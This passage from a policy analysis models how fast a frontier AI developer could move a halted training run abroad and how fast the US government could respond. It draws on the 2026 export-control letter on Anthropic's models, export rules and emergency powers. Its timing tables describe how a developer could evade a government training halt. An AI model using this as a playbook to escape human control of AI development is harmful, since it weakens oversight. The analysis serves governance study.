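| 5:21 pm | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrives |
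| About 10 pm | Anthropic has switched off both models for every customer |
| Sunday, June 14 | Anthropic's senior technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| Tuesday, June 16 | The talks end without an agreement |
| Friday, June 26 | Lutnick exempts some users of Mythos |
| Tuesday, June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the controls |
| Wednesday, July 1 | Fable is available again worldwide |

The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It also disputed the decision, arguing that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find too.

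Anthropic complied in about four hours and forty minutes. The government had taken roughly a day from Jassy's call to the letter, but Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The government's relations with Anthropic had also been poor since the Pentagon's contract dispute with the company. A government on good terms with a developer, or one that had never considered controls on it, might need much longer to decide.

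The first exemptions took two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which let organizations on an approved list use Mythos, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed restricted for another four days. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Officials could therefore use the letter to negotiate terms as well as to stop access.

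### Whether the letter was lawful

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes Lutnick's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. The most serious violations of the 2018 act carry up to 20 years in prison.

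The main objection is that using a model remotely is not an export. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS had long held that remote use of software or computing power was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the Commerce Department did not already have that power.

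Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access was not enough. The government could answer that a rival can copy some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on a large number of Fable's answers. But the EAR don't treat a finished computer program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

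*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another argument for the government, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they help people build tools for cyberattacks. This argument would support controlling those answers, but it is harder to see how it would justify banning every foreign user from asking the model anything.

The military-intelligence ground has a similar problem, because the section applies to a set of countries that includes China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, also asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

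Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Both judgments were about a public product that people used remotely, and an order against moving a model abroad would be easier to defend. Copying a checkpoint to another country transfers the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein calls the "cleanest fit" for export control. A half-trained model is also not public, so the developer could not rely on the EAR's exemption for published software. The government would still need to explain why a copy at an American company's own foreign site might reach a hostile intelligence service.

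The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

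Anthropic got its models back without a court ruling, but its separate dispute with the Pentagon suggests how long a ruling can take. The Pentagon acted against the company early in 2026. A judge found its measures "illegal and baseless" only in late August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

### Using such a letter against a move

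The June case is a poor guide to how hard it would be to stop a relocation, because officials had advantages they would lack against a developer that had decided to move secretly. Fable was a public product, so they could check directly whether Anthropic had obeyed. Another company had reported the problem to a cabinet secretary. Anthropic also had strong reasons to comply first and argue later, because it wanted to keep its business in the United States and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

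A letter about weights could still badly disrupt a move. If it required a license for all foreign nationals, as the June letter did, the developer could no longer let many of its engineers handle the model, even in California. The team restarting the run would shrink to American citizens and green card holders until the government granted exemptions. In June, Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks for exemptions, which covered only Mythos.

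Officials cannot use an export letter to order a company to stop training at home, and no American law clearly gives them that power. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It would not authorize a precautionary halt. A government might therefore have a firmer legal basis for stopping a company from moving its training abroad than for ordering the halt that prompted the move.

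The government could also send a letter to the companies that own the chips. A cloud company that received one would have to stop transferring the named model, and it has less to gain from contesting the letter than the developer. It can suspend a customer's account in minutes, wherever the data center is. If the weights were already at the foreign site, it is less clear what the letter could legally forbid, because renting out chips there is normally not an export. Officials might need a new rule.

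### The November 2026 rule

BIS has written a rule of that kind for Chinese companies. It requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule treats a change of use abroad as a transfer that needs a license. If a data center in Thailand already has the chips and later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner must apply for a license even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the owner had no part in the original sale.

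The limit, equal to about 760 H100s, applies to linked data centers as well as single ones. Sites count as linked if they share resources, balance work and copy data among themselves as one system. Suppose two linked sites each let a Chinese customer use 500 H100s. Each site is below the limit, but together they provide 1,000 H100s, so the license requirement applies. If a training run were split between countries, as DiLoCo allows, its sites would probably count as linked because they regularly merge their copies of the model.

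The rule would change very little for an American developer that moved one run abroad. It does not restrict computing for companies headquartered in the United States. Those companies are also exempt from the license requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, as long as someone reports the shipments.

A company that left the United States permanently would lose the exemption, which requires an American headquarters or ultimate parent. A developer that moved to Singapore, for example, would need licenses for any new chips it wanted there or in Malaysia. Moving to Britain would be easier, because it is not one of the five countries.

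For a government facing relocation, the rule's wording is most useful as a possible template. BIS could replace "headquartered in China" with "subject to an order to halt training" and keep most of the rest, including the treatment of linked sites and changes of use. But it might also copy the grace period, which gives data centers that already served Chinese companies 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue serving them. A developer with 32,500 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

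### Why the rule took four years

BIS restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, and a year later BIS asked for public comments on what to do about cloud computing. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many chips many countries could buy, but the next administration abandoned it. The rule on remote access did not come until November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

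Formalities took up very little of the four years. BIS released the final text in mid-November, and it took effect when it was published on November 19. The 2018 act lets BIS skip the usual advance notice. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but companies have to obey in the meantime. The delay came because two administrations disagreed about how to control chips, companies objected to losing customers, and the government had to decide how much it was willing to restrict its allies.

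Because a letter affects only one company, it avoids many of these arguments but cannot stop another developer or a cloud company that has not received one. A government that expected several developers to move would need either a separate letter for each company or a rule drafted in advance.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president another way to act quickly. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can block payments and other transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury Department has used these powers to freeze assets within days, as it did with Russia's central bank in February 2022. It has also banned certain cloud services for customers in Russia.

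The president could probably block a relocating developer's payments for computing, because a contract with a foreign data center owner such as G42 involves foreign property. But the law requires a threat that comes mostly from abroad, and a San Francisco company that wants to keep training doesn't fit that description well. The government would have to argue that the foreign site creates the danger, for example because another state might seize the model there.

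IEEPA is weaker against the transfer of files. Its Berman Amendment stops the president from using the law to regulate "informational materials", such as books and films. According to Harvard Law Review, a model and its answers arguably qualify, and Legion made that argument in its lawsuit. Export law has no equivalent limit, although the First Amendment could protect some published code. Officials would therefore do better to use export law for the weights and IEEPA for the money.

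### The Netherlands and Nexperia

The Dutch government has already tried to stop a technology company from shifting its operations abroad. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025, Dutch officials feared that its chief executive was moving technology and production to China. On September 30, the economy minister used a law from 1952, the Goods Availability Act, for the first time. His order barred Nexperia for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff without permission. The next day an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive.

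The Netherlands thus froze a company in a day, using an old law passed to secure supplies of essential goods in an emergency. The order worked within the Netherlands but not in China. On October 4, China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries began to run short. The Chinese unit told its staff that they could ignore instructions from the Dutch headquarters. The minister suspended the order on November 19, after 50 days.

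An American order to a developer with a training run in the Gulf could meet the same difficulty. The headquarters might obey while the foreign site kept working, if the host government wanted it to and local staff could run it. The host could also retaliate. Malaysia and the UAE have much less economic power over the United States than China has over Europe, so they would be less able to make it back down, but delaying the order for a few weeks would not require that.

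### How long each stage takes

The first section divided response time into noticing, deciding and complying. This section treats drafting separately because a government can draft an order before it needs one. The estimates measure time from when officials have credible information about a move. They are judgments based on the few cases above.

| Stage | June 2026 letter | Letter to an American developer or cloud company | Order that needs a foreign government's help | New general rule |
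|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Less than a day | 1 day to 3 weeks | 1 to 8 weeks | 6 months to 4 years |
| Drafting | About 4 hours at most | Up to 3 days | 1 to 2 weeks | Mostly during the decision |
| Compliance | Less than 5 hours | 1 to 7 days | 1 to 4 weeks | Up to 90 days |
| Total | About a day | 2 days to a month | 3 to 14 weeks | More than 6 months |

Deciding usually takes the longest, as it did in June. Officials have to agree on whether the information is reliable, which law to use and how much economic damage they will accept. The departments of Commerce, Defense, State and the Treasury may all want to be consulted. In June the decision took less than a day because two cabinet secretaries were personally involved and relations with the company were already poor. For a developer that officials trusted, a week or two of meetings seems more likely.

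Engineers can save a checkpoint and stop a training run in minutes. Most of the time allowed for compliance is for lawyers to read the order and for the company to decide whether to obey. If it refused, the government would have to go to the company's cloud provider or bank, or to a court, which could take the full week or longer.

If the site has a foreign owner, American officials would first have to persuade the host government, which might want evidence, compensation or a promise of chips in return. They could also threaten to withhold future chips, a stronger threat against a site that is still growing, such as Stargate UAE, than against a finished one that already has all the chips a run needs. BIS already warns in the November rule that countries that tolerate evasion may face new license requirements and import restrictions.

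A lawsuit delays an order only if a judge suspends it, because a company must otherwise obey while the case goes on. A judge can temporarily suspend an order within days if the company persuades the judge that it is likely to win and would suffer lasting harm. The 2018 act makes that harder by excluding the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a developer would have to argue that the government had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. But even a one-week suspension would give a developer time to copy its training state abroad many times over, and a later victory for the government would not bring the files back.

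## Comparing relocation time with response time

A government would probably be too late to stop a developer from restarting one training run at a foreign site the developer already uses. The government would usually have enough time to stop the same run from restarting at an unfamiliar site, and far more than enough to stop a whole research program or company from leaving.

### The model

A developer can copy files, look for chips and move staff at the same time, but it cannot set up a cluster before it has one. So:

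relocation time = the longest of (copying, securing capacity, moving essential staff) + bring-up

Response time is still the sum of noticing, deciding and compliance.

Suppose copying takes 21 days, finding a cluster takes 75, moving staff takes 35 and bring-up takes 30. Relocation time is 75 + 30 = 105 days, and faster copying would not shorten it. Each day saved on the search would bring the restart forward by a day, until the search took 35 days and moving staff became the slowest step.

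A government that slows down copying also gains no time unless copying becomes the slowest task. With a cap of 100 megabits per second, a 14-terabyte training state would take 13 days to transfer. If the developer needs 7 days to clear chips at a site it already uses, the cap would delay the restart by 6 days, but it would cause no delay in the 105-day example.

When tasks run in parallel, uncertainty about how long each will take tends to lengthen the total time. If three independent tasks each have an even chance of taking 10 or 30 days, each takes 20 days on average. But the chance that all three finish in 10 days is only one in eight, so the longest takes 27.5 days on average. This matters only when the tasks take about equally long, and in most of the cases below, securing capacity takes much longer than the other tasks.

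### Estimates for the three grades

The table gives low, middle and high estimates in days, which are judgments based on the ranges in earlier sections. "Deciding" includes drafting the order. One run at a new operator's cluster has its own column because it falls between grades 1 and 2.

| | Grade 1: one run, site already in use | One run, new operator | Grade 2: all training | Grade 3: whole company |
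|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 21 / 42 | 7 / 21 / 42 | 7 / 21 / 42 |
| Securing capacity | 1 / 7 / 14 | 21 / 75 / 120 | 180 / 365 / 670 | 670 / 1,030 / no limit |
| Moving essential staff | 0, since they work remotely | 21 / 35 / 56 | 21 / 35 / 56 | 180 / 365 / 730 |
| Bring-up | 2 / 4 / 7 | 14 / 30 / 49 | 14 / 30 / 49 | 14 / 60 / 365 |
| Relocation time | 3 / 11 / 21 | 35 / 105 / 169 | 194 / 395 / 719 | 684 / 1,090 / no limit |
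| Noticing | 7 / 30 / 120 | 14 / 35 / 70 | 1 / 14 / 28 | 1 / 14 / 28 |
| Deciding | 1 / 10 / 24 | 1 / 10 / 24 | 1 / 10 / 24 | 14 / 40 / 70 |
| Compliance | 1 / 3 / 7 | 1 / 3 / 7 | 1 / 3 / 7 | 7 / 14 / 28 |
| Response time | 9 / 43 / 151 | 16 / 48 / 101 | 3 / 27 / 59 | 22 / 68 / 126 |
| Margin at middle values | −32 | +57 | +368 | +1,022 |
| Full range of margins | −148 to +12 | −66 to +153 | +135 to +716 | +558 or more |

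The first three columns apply if an American order to the developer or its cloud company is enough, and the last applies if the United States needs a foreign government's help.

Which side would finish first is fairly clear in three of the four cases. In grade 1, the government responds before the relocation is complete only if it is quick and the developer is slow. In grades 2 and 3, it responds in time even if everything goes badly for it.

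For one run at a new operator, either the relocation or the response could finish first. If the operator is foreign and the United States needs the host government's help, response time rises to 89 days and the margin falls from 57 days to 16. Training can also start, slowly and with many interruptions, about two weeks after the developer gets access. In the foreign-operator case, training would start on day 89, the day the order took effect.

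The estimates for securing capacity in grade 2 are the least reliable, because no developer has tried to move its whole training program. The low estimate of six months is based on how fast Anthropic's compute spending grew in 2026, and the high one is the typical wait for a new data center in the UAE. A developer would get its chips in stages, so it could restart its most important run on the first cluster, long before it had room for all its experiments. A government therefore shouldn't assume it has a year before any training resumes.

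### One case in full: post-training at a site already in use

Suppose the US government orders a developer to stop training but lets it keep serving customers. The developer has just finished pretraining a model that should take 10²⁶ FLOP in total, half of it for RL. It also serves customers with 50,000 H100-equivalents at a foreign site owned by an American cloud company.

| Day | Developer | Government |
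|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts copying the weights and RL environments, and moves customers' requests to chips in the United States | Has no sign of the move |
| 2 | Has finished copying | |
| 7 | Has cleared the chips and starts testing the trainer, graders and environments | |
| 14 | Starts RL | |
| 30 | | Gets credible information |
| 40 | | Sends a letter to the developer and the cloud company |
| 43 | Stops training | |

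The margin is 14 − 43 = −29 days, which leaves the developer 29 days to train. The RL stage would take 59 days on these chips, so the developer would complete about half of it. If RL were a quarter of the model's total compute, 29 days would be just enough to finish it.

Half of the RL probably delivers more than half of the improvement, because Khatri and colleagues' curve flattens as compute grows. If the full stage would have brought the model to 80 percent of the largest possible gain, half the stage would bring it to about 50 percent. The developer also keeps its latest checkpoint, which it could use or train further unless the order covers that too.

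The next table varies the two least certain inputs and keeps the combined time for deciding and compliance fixed at 13 days. The two-day column assumes the developer and its cloud company must report any large training job abroad.

| Relocation time | Noticing takes 2 days | 7 days | 30 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −8 | −13 | −36 | −126 |
| 14 days | −1 | −6 | −29 | −119 |
| 28 days | +13 | +8 | −15 | −105 |

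Without the reporting duty, the government acts in time in only one of the nine combinations. With it, the developer in the main example gets one day of RL instead of 29. If officials had also drafted the order in advance and needed only 3 days to decide, the order would take effect on day 8, six days before RL could start.

### Changing one input at a time

| | Grade 1 | One run, new operator | Grade 2 |
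|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimates | −32 | +57 | +368 |
| Developer prepares before the order | −40 | −18 | +38 |
| More foreign capacity in 2028 | −32 | +20 | +368 |
| Government learns after 120 days | −122 | −28 | +262 |

Preparation before the order matters most for a run at a new operator. If the developer has already signed a contract, copied its files and arranged its staff, only bring-up remains, and the margin falls from +57 to −18 days. At a site already in use, preparation saves only eight days. In grade 2, preparation could save most of a year, but the developer would have to rent hundreds of thousands of chips in advance, which investors and officials would notice.

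Ordinary expansion prepares a developer to relocate even if the developer has no plan to, because each foreign site it starts using shortens a possible move from 105 days to 11. A government therefore learns more from an up-to-date list of the foreign sites each developer uses than from trying to work out the developer's intentions.

The 2028 row assumes that a larger supply of foreign chips halves the search for a new cluster. Grade 1 doesn't change, because the developer already has its site. Grade 2 changes little, because a developer's own needs will probably grow about as fast as the foreign supply.

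More foreign capacity has another effect, which the margin leaves out. In grade 1 the developer trains abroad for about 32 days before an order stops it. With 50,000 H100-equivalents, it could do a little over half of a 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining run in that time. With the whole first phase of Stargate UAE, it could finish one in 12 days. By the end of 2028, the largest foreign site might have 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 22 days. So a delay that costs a government half a training run today could cost it a much larger, finished model in two years. (A developer would rarely have a whole site to itself. With half of that one, it would get about 73 percent of the way.)

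If the government learns late, it cannot respond in time to any case that involves a single run. If it took 120 days to notice, a 90-day run at a site already in use would be over before the order arrived. But a whole research program takes so long to move that the government could learn very late and still respond in time. If officials took six months to notice, about as long as China waited before it investigated Manus, response time would be 193 days, one day less than the fastest estimate for grade 2.

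### Woodruff's argument that companies cannot leave

Anders Woodruff made the case against relocation in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in February 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Woodruff argues that a company trying to escape the US government's leverage altogether would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, and that the president could block most of these without asking Congress.

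Shipping chips abroad is an export even if the company keeps ownership of them. Smugglers often move a few thousand at a time, while a frontier company would need to move millions. The company could try to buy new chips abroad, but the United States could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any chipmaker that supplied it. The government could also use emergency powers to freeze the company's transactions with foreigners. Every large international bank wants to keep doing business in America, so the company would struggle even to pay salaries. Cloud providers, shipping companies and advisers would face the same penalties for helping.

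Woodruff also expects the government to notice and to care. A frontier company's exit would be like the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Staff could still leave as individuals, but they would lose their lead without the chips, money and model weights. Woodruff concludes that companies can't credibly threaten to leave as a way to avoid regulation.

Four months later, the June 2026 letter showed that the government could indeed act quickly.

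Critics doubt that the government would be so determined, since it has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and has welcomed American data centers in the Gulf. Woodruff answers that chip sales earn money for American companies and that the government can stop them later, whereas it can hardly force a departed company to return. This is a good argument about a company that leaves, but it is weaker for a single training run at a foreign site owned by an American cloud company, because the cloud company still gets paid and the developer has not left the country.

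The argument is weakest for weights. Woodruff writes that taking the intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but no general export control on weights is now in force, so this is usually true only after the government has issued an order. *The Fable Fiasco*, from R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as inventories that officials can track by serial number. Chips have serial numbers and payments go through banks, but copied files have no comparable chokepoint. The government could partly fix this in advance. Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department could in principle have put Anthropic's models on its control list, instead of treating access to them as an export.

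The emergency powers may also be weaker than they look. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out in a comment that the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that the emergency economic powers law does not authorize peacetime tariffs. The court held it against the government that no earlier president had used the law that way, and no president has used it to slow down a technology either. Woodruff considers the ruling very different because tariffs are taxes rather than outright restrictions. Presidents have often used the law to block payments, so Woodruff is probably right about payments, but the reader's objection is stronger against using the law to regulate training directly.

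For a full departure, the model above leads to the same conclusion as Woodruff's, since grade 3 leaves the government more than 550 days to spare even in the worst case. But little of the argument applies to a single run, because the chips are already abroad, an existing contract covers the payments, and 10 to 20 people can restart the run from their usual desks. Woodruff suggests that the appearance of a highly capable model without any visible training would reveal stolen or smuggled intellectual property. That would help only after the developer released the model or someone leaked its abilities.

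Woodruff says that a company relying on American cloud providers stays within the government's reach. An order would therefore eventually stop a grade 1 run, but it could arrive a month after training had started.

### Leicht's argument for a gradual move

In March 2026 Leicht reached a similar conclusion about a sudden exit, arguing that American computing and capital markets tie frontier developers to the country. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories", for example, would not open before 2028. If a company left but tried to keep using its American data centers, the government could restrict that too.

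When Leicht wrote, Anthropic was hoping to be the first large AI developer to go public. Moving would have meant starting again with investors on a smaller stock exchange, while OpenAI went first. Anthropic also believed that the next year or two would be decisive, so it would be especially unwilling to lose time. Leicht therefore thought that a public European offer would only hurt Anthropic. The offer would make the company look disloyal, and it would give the company no bargaining power because the US government knew Anthropic couldn't accept.

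The part about timing is out of date, since Anthropic went public in the United States in November 2026. But the listing ties the company even more closely to American investors, who would sell quickly if it defied the government.

Leicht is more hopeful about a slow shift, in which allied countries attract part of a developer's work. They would offer government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, and quick permits for data centers. They would also relax copyright and data protection rules so that developers could train at least as freely there as in America. Leicht sees these changes to the rules as essential, because a company might otherwise open large offices abroad but keep all its important work at home. The United States would stay informed and could set limits.

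Woodruff disagrees and expects even a gradual shift to provoke a strong reaction. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. President Trump threatened in November to tax American companies that build AI data centers abroad, which fits Woodruff's view. But OpenAI's Malaysian contract and the Abu Dhabi campus have gone ahead, and the November export rule exempts American companies from its new license requirements in five countries. For now, the government tolerates a good deal of gradual movement when it looks like American companies expanding.

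The capital argument, like the argument about chips, is mostly about moving whole companies. A single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $400 million, which a frontier developer could pay without raising money. If Leicht's gradual plan succeeded, it would also put contracts, chips, staff and working training software in allied countries. Having these in place accounts for nearly all the difference between a 105-day relocation and an 11-day one. The two authors are right that a company can't leave quickly, but a government could accept both arguments and still fail to stop the next model from being trained.

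### What a delay of weeks is worth

Whether a month of training abroad matters depends partly on how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Over a shorter period it grows by a factor of

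2^(days / 110)

The length of tasks that AI models can do would increase by about 20 percent in the 29 days of the worked case. Public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, so that limit would rise to about 32 hours. The increase would be 30 percent over a six-week delay and 76 percent over a 90-day run.

The growth rate seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the 29-day figure at 18 to 23 percent. The task lengths are much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

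They may also be of little use for judging ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew by less than 20 percent a month between June and October, much more slowly than the extrapolation implied.

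The trend also averages over many models and years of research, while a relocated run produces one model. A developer could gain far more than 20 percent at once if it finished a nearly complete model in those 29 days, or almost nothing if it had barely started.

Anthropic's recent delay suggests that stopping one training run may achieve little. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added this postponement to its model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

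Restrictions on research have a much larger effect in the same group's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed one such restriction, a waiting period during which a developer would be barred from using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
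| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence |
| No more than 15 percent of compute for improving AI capabilities | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

The two middle rows come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the group's latest model, and the last row comes from Dean and Larsen. A waiting period delays progress by more than its own length because it applies to every new model, but by less than one might expect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The rows measure delays to different events, and all the estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Comparing the rows is more useful than relying on any single number.

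For relocation, this suggests that a government loses relatively little if it halts a developer's research at home but one training run continues abroad for a month. It would lose much more if the developer then used the new model to speed up research, or if that run produced a dangerous ability. An order should therefore cover both training abroad and the use of any resulting model.

A month of extra training matters more to the company than to the world. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that trained for 29 days while its rivals obeyed a halt could gain a large part of a typical lead. So even if evasion barely changed when dangerous AI arrived, it could put the companies that complied at a disadvantage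 and make the next halt harder to agree on.

The value of a delay also depends on what happens when the halt ends. *Cruxes for overhang*, an earlier post from AI Impacts, describes two extremes. Progress could resume at its old rate, leaving a developer behind by the full length of the halt, or it could jump to where it would have been without the halt. The post's answer is somewhere in between, partly because a very large run goes better if the developer has recently done a smaller one. Unlike its rivals, a developer that kept training abroad would have that experience when the halt ended.

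A developer has less reason to move if it expects a halt to end soon. Moving a run to a new operator takes about 105 days, so if the halt is due to end in 90 days, the developer would restart sooner by waiting. It could restart in 11 days at a site it already uses, so moving there would save time even if the halt lasted only a few weeks.
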